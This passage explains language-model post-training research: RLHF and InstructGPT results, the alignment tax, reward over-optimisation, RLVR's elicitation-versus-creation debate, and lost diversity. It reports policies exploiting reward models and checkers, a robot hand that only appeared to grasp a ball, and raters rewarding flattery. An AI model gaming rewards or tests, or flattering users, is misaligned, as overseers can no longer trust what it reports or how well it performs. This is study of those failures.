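Post-training took far less computation than pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second) and reinforcement learning with the pretraining mix took 60, while pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI says the training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, reasoning that the procedure has a limited ability to teach new ones because it uses less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

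The backflipping robot shows that training with few resources is, on its own, weak evidence that a model already had the abilities it displays afterward. But GPT-3 already had some of InstructGPT's abilities. In one of Ouyang and colleagues' examples, the prompt contains a short program and asks what one of its lists is for. In one attempt, GPT-3 responded with four multiple-choice options, as if it were writing an exam, but it answered the question in about half of its attempts. InstructGPT explained the list's purpose, though not quite correctly.

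InstructGPT's fine-tuning data contained very little code or text in languages other than English. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. This example suggests that training on English requests made the model more likely to try to carry out any request. But the researchers chose the prompt to illustrate this behaviour and didn't measure how often it occurs. InstructGPT also often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

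The training generalised less well to questions with false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories, including that eating them helps the brain leave its altered state. The researchers suspect this happened because few training prompts contained a false premise.

Following instructions more reliably also made the model more harmful when the instructions were harmful. Ouyang and colleagues had the 175-billion-parameter models continue passages, many of which were already toxic, and measured the toxicity of the continuations with an automatic scorer:

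| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, the two models produced about equally toxic text. Instructions changed GPT-3's toxicity score by at most 0.054, but they lowered InstructGPT's by 0.038 or raised it by 0.166, depending on the instruction. RLHF therefore preserved the model's ability to write toxic text and made it easier to elicit. This is an expected result of training against a reward model whose labellers put helpfulness first.

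### The alignment tax

Training on customers' requests made the model worse at some other tasks, a cost that OpenAI calls an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues worry that a high tax would encourage people to use more capable but less aligned models. They tested the 175-billion-parameter models on DROP, which asks questions that require some reasoning about a passage, SQuADv2, another reading test, and translation from French to English. Each model took the tests with and without worked examples in the prompt:

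| Task | Examples in prompt | GPT-3 | RLHF without the mix | RLHF with the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuADv2 | No | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 | Yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Translation | No | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Translation | Yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The pretraining mix reduced the losses on all three tasks. With the mix, the model scored 12 points below GPT-3 on DROP when the prompt had no examples, but only 2 points below when it had some. Most of that loss was therefore in the model's default behavior, and a better prompt could largely reverse it. The scoring probably contributed, because DROP measures word overlap with a short reference answer, such as "25 to 44", and a correct answer in a full sentence loses points. A model with only supervised fine-tuning showed the same pattern, scoring 15.8 without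 examples and 35.9 with them, so reinforcement learning was probably not the main cause.

Without the mix, examples in the prompt helped less. Even with them, the model scored 18 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and 13 points below on translation. These scores can't show whether the model had lost the abilities or would have used them under a different kind of elicitation.

Increasing the KL penalty worked less well than adding the mix. Ouyang and colleagues tested larger penalties on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, without the mix and with GPT-3 itself as the reference model. Even with β at 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 didn't fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. A mix weight of 20 or more restored the scores with little loss of reward. The penalty probably worked less well because it applies only to responses to customers' prompts, so it does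 little to preserve what the model does with other text, while the mix trains the model on that text directly.

The mix didn't remove the problem entirely. When the researchers trained the small model for twice as long, its scores on the two reading tests fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below them.

### Over-optimisation

In RLHF, optimising the reward model's score improves responses at first, but beyond some point the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target.

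The four-answer example needs only one mistake to show this. Suppose that one time in 10,000 the reference model gives a long, confident and wrong answer, in place of one of its quiz questions. People would give that answer −2, but the reward model gives it 6. Here is how the best policy changes as β falls:

| | Share of wrong answers | Average score from the reward model | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
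| Reference model | 0.01% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| β = 1 | 1.0% | 1.99 | 1.91 |
| β = 0.5 | 26.4% | 3.63 | 1.52 |
| β = 0.25 | 99.4% | 5.98 | −1.97 |

At β = 1, the mistake hardly matters, and the policy is much better than the reference model. At β = 0.25, the wrong answer has become the default, and the average learned reward is highest. A developer who sees only that average would think training was going very well. Testing the reward model on the reference model's ordinary responses probably wouldn't reveal a mistake that affects one in 10,000 of them, either.

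Measuring this with people would take a huge number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model instead. They chose the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" model, treated its scores as true quality, and had it label 100,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised language models against these smaller reward models. Because the gold model could score any response, they could track this stand-in for true quality throughout the optimisation.

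Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed one curve for best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n responses, and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The starting model scores zero. The constant a reflects the early gains, and b reflects how quickly they turn into losses. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. If the curves hold that far, best-of-n has lost all its gains at four times the KL divergence at its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data with n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it with n up to 60,000.

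Larger reward models had a smaller b, so policies could improve more before quality fell. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same ones four times gave no benefit. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it was better to begin with, but the quality of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

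KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning required a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at the same reward-model score, the methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in quality to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose its score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting responses that score two points higher then gives, on average, one point of real improvement and one point of noise, so quality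 rises less than the score does but never falls.

New comparisons should reduce this second problem. If a developer splits training into k rounds and trains a new reward model before each, the reinforcement learning formula predicts that the final gold score will be higher by b · d · log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions.

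DPO can also over-optimise, although it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fitted DPO and similar methods. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence for the exact formula of the first curve is weak.

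### How many comparisons a given amount of training needs

Gao and colleagues could not find a clear formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a fraction p of all possible responses relevant. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that

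average gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The limit from the data arises because the best of n normally distributed rewards is on average at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean, which grows very slowly with n. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K applies even to a policy optimized with exact knowledge of every reward, because finding better responses requires moving away from the reference model.

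Developers should therefore increase K roughly in line with log(pM). A smaller K doesn't make full use of the comparisons, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Extra data also has sharply diminishing returns. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), a developer with a thousand comparisons would need a trillion to double it.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach with each. For the smallest size, the proposed curve, based on √(log M), explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a curve based on log M, 80.3% for one based on √M, and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The results for this size therefore barely distinguish between √(log M) and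 log M. With noise-free labels, the proposed curve did significantly better for the larger reward models.

Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and reweighted existing samples in a way that imitates the best policy's formula. They did not train a policy, so their results leave out the effects of limited sampling and shared parameters. They also increased M by adding new prompts with 300 comparisons each. Collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less.

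Replacing people with a gold reward model probably makes over-optimisation look milder than it is. Gao and colleagues note that their measurements omit the difference between what labellers choose and what they want. Labellers sometimes choose a response that only appears to do what they asked. In Christiano and colleagues' work, for example, a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as though it was grasping a ball when it wasn't.

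## Training on checkable answers: new abilities or old ones used more often

The raters misjudged the robot hand because they went by how the grasp looked. For some tasks, a program can check the result instead, by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer or by running tests on a piece of code. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the result of this check as the reward. Models trained this way solve many more problems on the first attempt, but researchers disagree about why. Some think the training mostly makes the model default to solutions that the base model could already produce. Others think it can also build new abilities.

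### One training step

Each step has three parts:

1. The policy writes several answers to each problem in a batch.
2. A program checks every answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training algorithm makes the tokens in the correct answers more probable and the tokens in the wrong ones less probable.

The next step uses the updated policy. In their own training runs for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 128 problems per step and eight answers to each.

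The standard algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO. Instead of PPO's second network for estimating the expected reward, it uses the average reward of the whole group of answers to the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation within the group)

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the algorithm makes the tokens in correct answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem in that step.

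The policy therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before it can learn to solve it reliably. If its chance of success is 30%, a group of eight answers contains both right and wrong ones 94% of the time. With a 2% chance, that falls to 15%, and with a one-in-a-million chance, it almost never happens.

In RLHF, the policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes. RLVR has no reward model, but the policy can still exploit the checker. An answer that is right for the wrong reasons gets full reward, and so does faulty code that passes weak tests. A check on the final answer also gives no credit for a clear explanation or a promising start. The KL penalty helps guard against a faulty reward model. That protection matters less in RLVR, so some developers omit the penalty, as Yue and colleagues did in most of their runs.

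### More solved at once, fewer solved in total

Suppose a base model solves one problem with a chance of 0.30 per attempt and another with a chance of 0.02. After training, the chances are 0.95 and 0 (the numbers are invented). The average pass@k changes like this:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 41.9% | 50.0% |
| 7 | 52.5% | 50.0% |
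| 64 | 86.3% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50.0% |

The trained model is far better for a user who tries once, but the base model is better for a user who can make seven or more attempts and check the answers automatically.

The model can get worse at the second problem because both problems depend on the same weights. The first produces a useful group in almost every step, but the second does so in only 15% of steps. If the problems need different approaches, the frequent updates from the first can make the model less likely to use the approach the second needs.

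Sampling cannot show that a model's chance of solving a problem is exactly zero. If 256 attempts all fail, the true chance could still be as high as about 1%. A fall in pass@256 therefore shows that solutions have become rarer, but not that the model has lost the ability.

### Evidence that training selects existing solutions

Yue and colleagues found this crossover in real models. They compared base models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with versions that other groups had trained using RLVR. On six sets of mathematics problems, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level technical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts. On a harder test, one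 trained model led its base model by almost 30% with one attempt but fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

The same pattern appeared in programming and in questions about images. The starting models in these tests had already been through other post-training, so the results show what RLVR adds to a post-trained model.

In one of Yue and colleagues' own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Training raised the success rate on many problems to nearly 100% but also increased the number of problems the model never solved. On the 2024 AIME, the trained model solved almost no problems that its base model couldn't.

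They also measured how probable the trained model's solutions are under the base model, using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A low perplexity means that the base model assigns the text a high probability. The trained model's solutions had perplexities similar to those of the base model's own more typical solutions. This comparison covers only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model, so it adds only a little support to the pass@k results.

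If RLVR mainly makes probable solutions more probable, a different way of sampling from the base model should achieve much of the same improvement. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by drawing whole replies from the power distribution

P(reply) ∝ p(reply)^α

with α = 4, where p is the base model's own probability. If one reply is twice as probable as another, it becomes 16 times as probable.

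Lowering the temperature sharpens each token's distribution separately, which can favour a different reply from the one the power distribution favours. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one opening word leads to a single reply with a probability of 40%, and another leads to two replies with 30% each. At a temperature of 1/4, the program picks the second word 84% of the time, because its two replies total 60%. Under the power distribution, it picks the first word 61% of the time, because that word leads to the most probable complete reply. Using the power distribution could therefore help with reasoning, where a likely first step may lead only to weak solutions.

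Computing the power distribution exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible replies, so Karan and Du approximate it. The program generates a block of 192 tokens, picks a random earlier point and rewrites everything after it. It keeps or rejects the rewrite at random, with odds that favour text to which the base model assigns a higher probability. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next block. It never checks an answer or changes the model's weights.

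Here are their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They used GRPO to train the comparison model on competition mathematics:

| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Model trained with GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

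In mathematics, lowering the temperature closed two thirds of the gap between the base model and the trained model, and power sampling closed 87%. With several attempts per problem, power sampling solved more problems than the trained model, and with many attempts it matched the base model. Power sampling used about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, and it repeats this extra computation for every reply, whereas training does its extra computation in advance.

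The study's programming comparison for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini-instruct is less informative than some of the others. The model scored 73.2% with power sampling and 13.4% after GRPO, but it had scored 21.3% before GRPO. The training had made it worse at programming, so the GRPO score was easy to beat.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked for the selection inside the models. They recorded a reasoning model's internal activations for each sentence it wrote. They then used a small sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations as combinations of a few recurring patterns, to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 kinds, which correspond to operations such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that operation when added to its activations.

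They then built a hybrid. Where the base model and the reasoning model agree on the next token, the hybrid writes that token. Where they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine which vector to add, and the base model writes the token with that push. The reasoning model therefore supplies the timing, and the base model supplies the content. On 500 competition problems, the scores were:

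| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | RLVR | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| ORZ-1.5B | RLVR | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| ORZ-7B | RLVR | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | RLVR | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | SFT on a stronger model's solutions | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

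Across three sets of problems, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained with RLVR while steering only 5–12% of the tokens. When the researchers replaced the vectors with random ones, two of the hybrids did worse than the base models. Choosing the kind of operation at random cut the recovery from about 77% to 20–28%.

However, the hybrid needs the reasoning model at every token, and the researchers trained its vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's choices. For the two larger RLVR models, it recovered about 90% of the gap on grade-school problems but only 49–60% on competition problems. Much of these models' gain on competition problems is therefore still unexplained and could include new abilities.

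Recovery was much lower for models that had learned from a stronger model's solutions, a method called distillation. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that distillation adds new ways of reasoning, though they acknowledge that their vectors may have failed to capture the change. Yue and colleagues' results support that conclusion, since a distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored well above its base model at every k they tested.

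Some newer and larger base models also have latent reasoning ability. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that open base models with 35 and 120 billion parameters can solve difficult tasks without examples in the prompt, even if they rarely succeed. RLVR could reinforce the successful attempts, but this result doesn't show what RLVR would add.

### Evidence that training builds new abilities

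If a base model already solves nearly every problem within 256 attempts, there is little room for training to raise pass@256. In a blog post, Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue that negative results on RLVR come largely from such tests. For their own experiments, they invented a task that no web page covers, so that the model would have room to improve.

In the main paper, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), each skill is predicting what a made-up function does to a string of letters. One function might reverse a string and another double its last letter, so applying them in that order to "cat" gives "tacc" (this example is invented). Yuan and colleagues first taught the model the individual functions through next-token training, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions.

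The trained model could apply unseen combinations of functions, including combinations of more than two. The skill also transferred to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results, so exposure to the problems alone can't explain the improvement. When reinforcement learning used only single functions, the model became very good at those but still couldn't combine them.

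Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled the pretraining too. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems, each needing 2 to 10 operations. They then applied GRPO to problems of different lengths and measured pass@128, counting a solution as correct only if every step was right.

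On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which matches Yue and colleagues' result on a smaller scale. But when the training problems needed 11 to 14 operations, pass@128 rose on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42%. Zhang and colleagues describe the useful training problems as being at the model's "edge of competence", where it fails often but not always.

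Another experiment varied the setting of the word problems, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Pretraining included long problems in one setting but only two-operation problems in the other. If the second setting made up at least 1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning could extend the model's skill to 20-operation problems in that setting. At 0.1% or less, it could not, so pretraining had to supply a small starting point, as it does for coverage.

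These gains can be real even if the model has learned no new operation. Suppose a model gets each operation right 70% of the time (again, an invented figure). It solves a 20-operation problem in only 0.08% of attempts, so its pass@128 is about 10%. If training raises its reliability to 95% per operation, it solves the same problem in 36% of attempts, and its pass@128 is close to 100%. Part of the dispute is about whether to count solved problems, which makes this look like a new ability, or correct operations, which makes it look like an old ability used more reliably.

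Not all experiments on combining skills match Yuan and colleagues' results. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but almost always failed when a problem needed both. Accuracy also stayed near zero on most problems that needed a different kind of strategy. The failure to combine skills is still consistent with Yuan and colleagues' finding that training on single functions isn't enough.

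*Select and Improve* (2026) uses chains of algebra exercises in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if supervised fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without them, it brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. This conflicts with the result of Yuan and colleagues, whose model apparently needed no such examples.

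The two models may have started with different chances of success on combined problems. If a model succeeds on one attempt in 50, eight attempts at each of 10,000 problems give it about 1,600 successes to learn from. If it succeeds on one attempt in a million, it has only about an 8% chance of getting at least one success. Neither experiment establishes that this caused the difference, but reporting pass@k on combined problems before training would help settle this.

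*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than they had trained on and find solutions with structures they had never seen. They learned to combine two subtasks of similar size before they learned long, lopsided chains, and some lopsided structures stayed difficult. The same change in average score could come from very different mixtures of these gains and failures.

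### Guesses, familiar problems and short runs

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k at large k. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Guessing favours whichever model gives more varied answers, usually the base model. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in under 5% of attempts. For grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25, and the trained model to 23 of 25. For AIME problems, the base model had at least one to 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model to 4 of 6.

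Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of the base models' successes, although the AIME sample is tiny. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass all of its tests.

Contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data, is harder to rule out. If a base model read a problem's solution during pretraining, it may reproduce that solution once in a few hundred attempts, and this weak recall would look like latent reasoning. Yue and colleagues also found the crossover on a set of programming problems published between August 2024 and January 2025, which were probably too recent for much of the models' pretraining data. Yuan and colleagues avoided contamination by generating their own tasks, as did Zhang and colleagues, but string functions and artificial word problems are very different from real mathematics.

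Reduced variety explains only part of the crossover. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but was still lower than the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty during training left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse. The penalty should help preserve variety, so this result is surprising and suggests that the reweighting formula is a poor guide to short training runs.

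Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained in a much larger run could overtake the base model. Raising the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly. Continuing a run may not be enough, however. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), extended training sometimes made programming scores fall sharply, or gains stopped while the KL divergence suddenly rose. The researchers responded by making the current policy the new reference model and restarting the optimiser. After this reset, the KL penalty no longer holds the policy close to the original base model, so it can move much further away overall.

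These experiments also used small models by the standards of 2026. Zhang and colleagues' models had 100 million parameters, and the largest models that Yue and colleagues and Venhoff and colleagues compared had 32 billion. Developers can train frontier systems for longer, on more varied problems and with tools that return new information. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger-scale training and interaction over several turns might let reinforcement learning extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. Their results describe the RLVR methods and open models of early 2025 and don't set a limit for current frontier systems.

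### What counts as out of reach

A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so in principle the base model could already produce nearly anything. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a more useful test based on a model's accessible support, the set of behaviours it can produce in practice with a limited budget for sampling, search and training. Post-training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours within this set more probable, and creates one if it changes the set.

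They reach this definition by writing post-training in the form of free energy, a quantity from physics that balances a system's energy against its disorder:

F(q) = E[ energy(x, y) ] + β · KL(q‖p₀)

Here q is the distribution after training and p₀ is the base model's. In reinforcement learning, the energy is the negative of the reward, so minimising F gives the same reweighting formula as in RLHF. In supervised fine-tuning, a response has low energy if it is more common in the examples than in the base model's output. Both methods therefore reweight the base model's distribution, but with different energies.

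The formula gives the odds between a response a and a response b after training:

log[ q(a)/q(b) ] = log[ p₀(a)/p₀(b) ] + ( R(a) − R(b) ) / β

Suppose the correct answer starts with a probability of 2%, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model becomes more likely to answer correctly than incorrectly once β falls below 0.26. If the correct answer starts at one in a million, β has to fall below 0.07. When Yue and colleagues used a KL penalty at all, they set β to 0.001. In theory, such a small penalty would make even extremely rare correct answers the default, but training has to find them first. This is why Li and Liu define support by what a limited search can reach.

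They distinguish four situations:

| Before training, the behaviour is | What training can do |
|---|---|
| Common, and well covered by examples or preferences | Make it more reliable |
| Rare, but present in many attempts | Make it common |
| Behind a series of unlikely intermediate steps | Reach it only if something changes how the model generates attempts, such as search, rewards for good steps, or tools |
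| Outside anything the model generates | Nothing, without new information or a different learning process |

The first two are elicitation, and the others require creation. The name of a training method doesn't determine whether it elicits or creates abilities. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can add behaviours that the base model almost never produces, as the distilled models suggest, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviours more frequent. Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can help create capabilities, but they attribute this to combining it with search, interaction or new information.

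Their paper is an argument without experiments, and it offers no single way to measure accessible support. The boundary between creation and elicitation also depends on how many attempts are allowed. A model with a 2% chance of solving the invented problem will probably fail in one attempt but almost certainly succeed at least once in 256, so the same training could count as creation under the first limit and elicitation under the second. Zhang and colleagues' longest problems are also hard to classify. The base model almost never solved them, yet training reached them through ordinary sampling on somewhat shorter problems, without a search procedure or outside tool. Repeated training changed which attempts the model made, and that may be enough to cross a barrier in small steps.

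Researchers who claim that training created an ability therefore need to specify the base model, the prompt, the number of attempts and the checker. Others can then test a claim such as "solved in 36% of attempts after training, and in none of 10,000 before."

### Choosing problems for the model to practise on

Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that the current model fails on a single attempt but solves within k attempts. The model learns little from easier problems and never earns a reward on harder ones. As the model improves, some problems that were too hard become useful, so developers should retest the pool periodically.

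Developers can also give the model some basic competence before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues tested mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that continues next-token training on a narrower set of data. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. They also found that the model exploited the checker less when they rewarded correct steps as well as correct answers.

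If users will need several skills at once, the training problems should combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on individual skills may not be enough for a model to combine them, and that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills. Its example is an assistant that must use the result of one database search to decide what to do next.

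*Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of existing problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. Training on these pairs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on three-part problems from 40.3% to 69.4%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58.5% to 78.4%. These averages don't show whether the base models would have solved the same problems with more attempts. Either way, the training helps developers who need the right answer on the first attempt.

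## Faults to look for: sameness, flattery and padding

Training that narrows the range of a model's answers helps when a problem has one right answer, but it makes the model repeat the same few answers when many would be good, as with requests for a joke or a shop name. Other faults arise because raters mistakenly reward habits such as agreeing with the user, writing too much, hedging and overusing a word. Ordinary benchmarks rarely penalise any of these faults, so developers have to test for each one specifically.

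### Variety before and after each stage

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a long-outdated Meta model, to summarise Reddit posts. They compared supervised fine-tuning alone, RLHF, and best-of-16 sampling from the supervised model. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries at a temperature of 1 and measured how much the summaries differed. They counted distinct sequences of words, averaged the similarity between the summaries' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and used a language model to check how often the summaries contradicted or implied one another.

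The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied in wording and meaning than the fine-tuned model's, though the measure of contradictions showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts also became a little more alike after RLHF, which suggests that the model had settled into one style. Best-of-16 sampling used the same reward model, yet its summaries of different posts were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the fine-tuned model's, so the reward model alone can't explain the loss of variety across posts.

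The RLHF models also beat the fine-tuned ones on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of input, as judged by GPT-4. Their advantage was larger on instructions with several steps, which differed most from the training data. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest RLHF for chatbots, whose users make many kinds of requests, and supervised fine-tuning for uses that need variety, such as writing stories.

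Kirk and colleagues found that raising the KL penalty lowered both quality and variety, even though the penalty holds the policy closer to the more varied fine-tuned model. Yue and colleagues had a similar result with RLVR, where a small penalty lowered pass@128.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested tasks on which a predictable model does badly. They compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base models of Meta's Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions of each. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models strongly favoured 7, and their answers were at least roughly ten times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have amplified a bias from pretraining.

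When asked for ten random numbers in a row, the post-trained models usually gave ten different numbers, which random draws would do only about once in 650 sequences. The base models' sequences most often contained three repeats, as random sequences do. A test that only counted how often each number appeared would have missed this, because avoiding repeats makes the counts more even.

In two games, the models played against a program that could read the probability of each of their moves and choose the best reply. One was rock-paper-scissors. In the other, the model picked a hiding place and the program searched one. The scores for the 70-billion-parameter models are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

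| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, after RLVR | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's own post-trained version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Tulu is an openly documented post-training recipe, so its rows show roughly what each stage contributed. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO caused nearly all the loss of randomness, and RLVR added little to it. Even the base model was far from random, since it often gave one move in rock-paper-scissors a probability of about one half.

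West and Potts also had people compare four-line poems in four contests, each on a different topic. In every contest, the poem judged most original was by the base model, but the one judged most pleasant never was. People's overall preferences correlated weakly with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). The evidence is weak because each model had only five poems per contest, but it suggests how preference training could make writing more pleasant and less original.

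### Whether different models give the same answer

If all the popular models tend to give the same answers, switching between them won't help a user who wants something different. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations with chatbots. They drew 50 responses per request from each model and measured how similar the responses' embeddings were, where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's own responses exceeded 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models gave exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

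These figures look less striking beside a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues' reference figure of 0.1 to 0.2 came from randomly paired responses, which usually answered different requests. Two product descriptions for a phone case will score far higher even if their ideas differ completely, because they share a subject, vocabulary and format.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured the similarity between pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some extra sameness remains after accounting for this baseline. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so it is unknown whether people would have varied more.

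Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the responses of 25 models formed two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and had a language model label what each of the 750 responses compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of them and the weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In a set of Jiang and colleagues' responses, from 43 models, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

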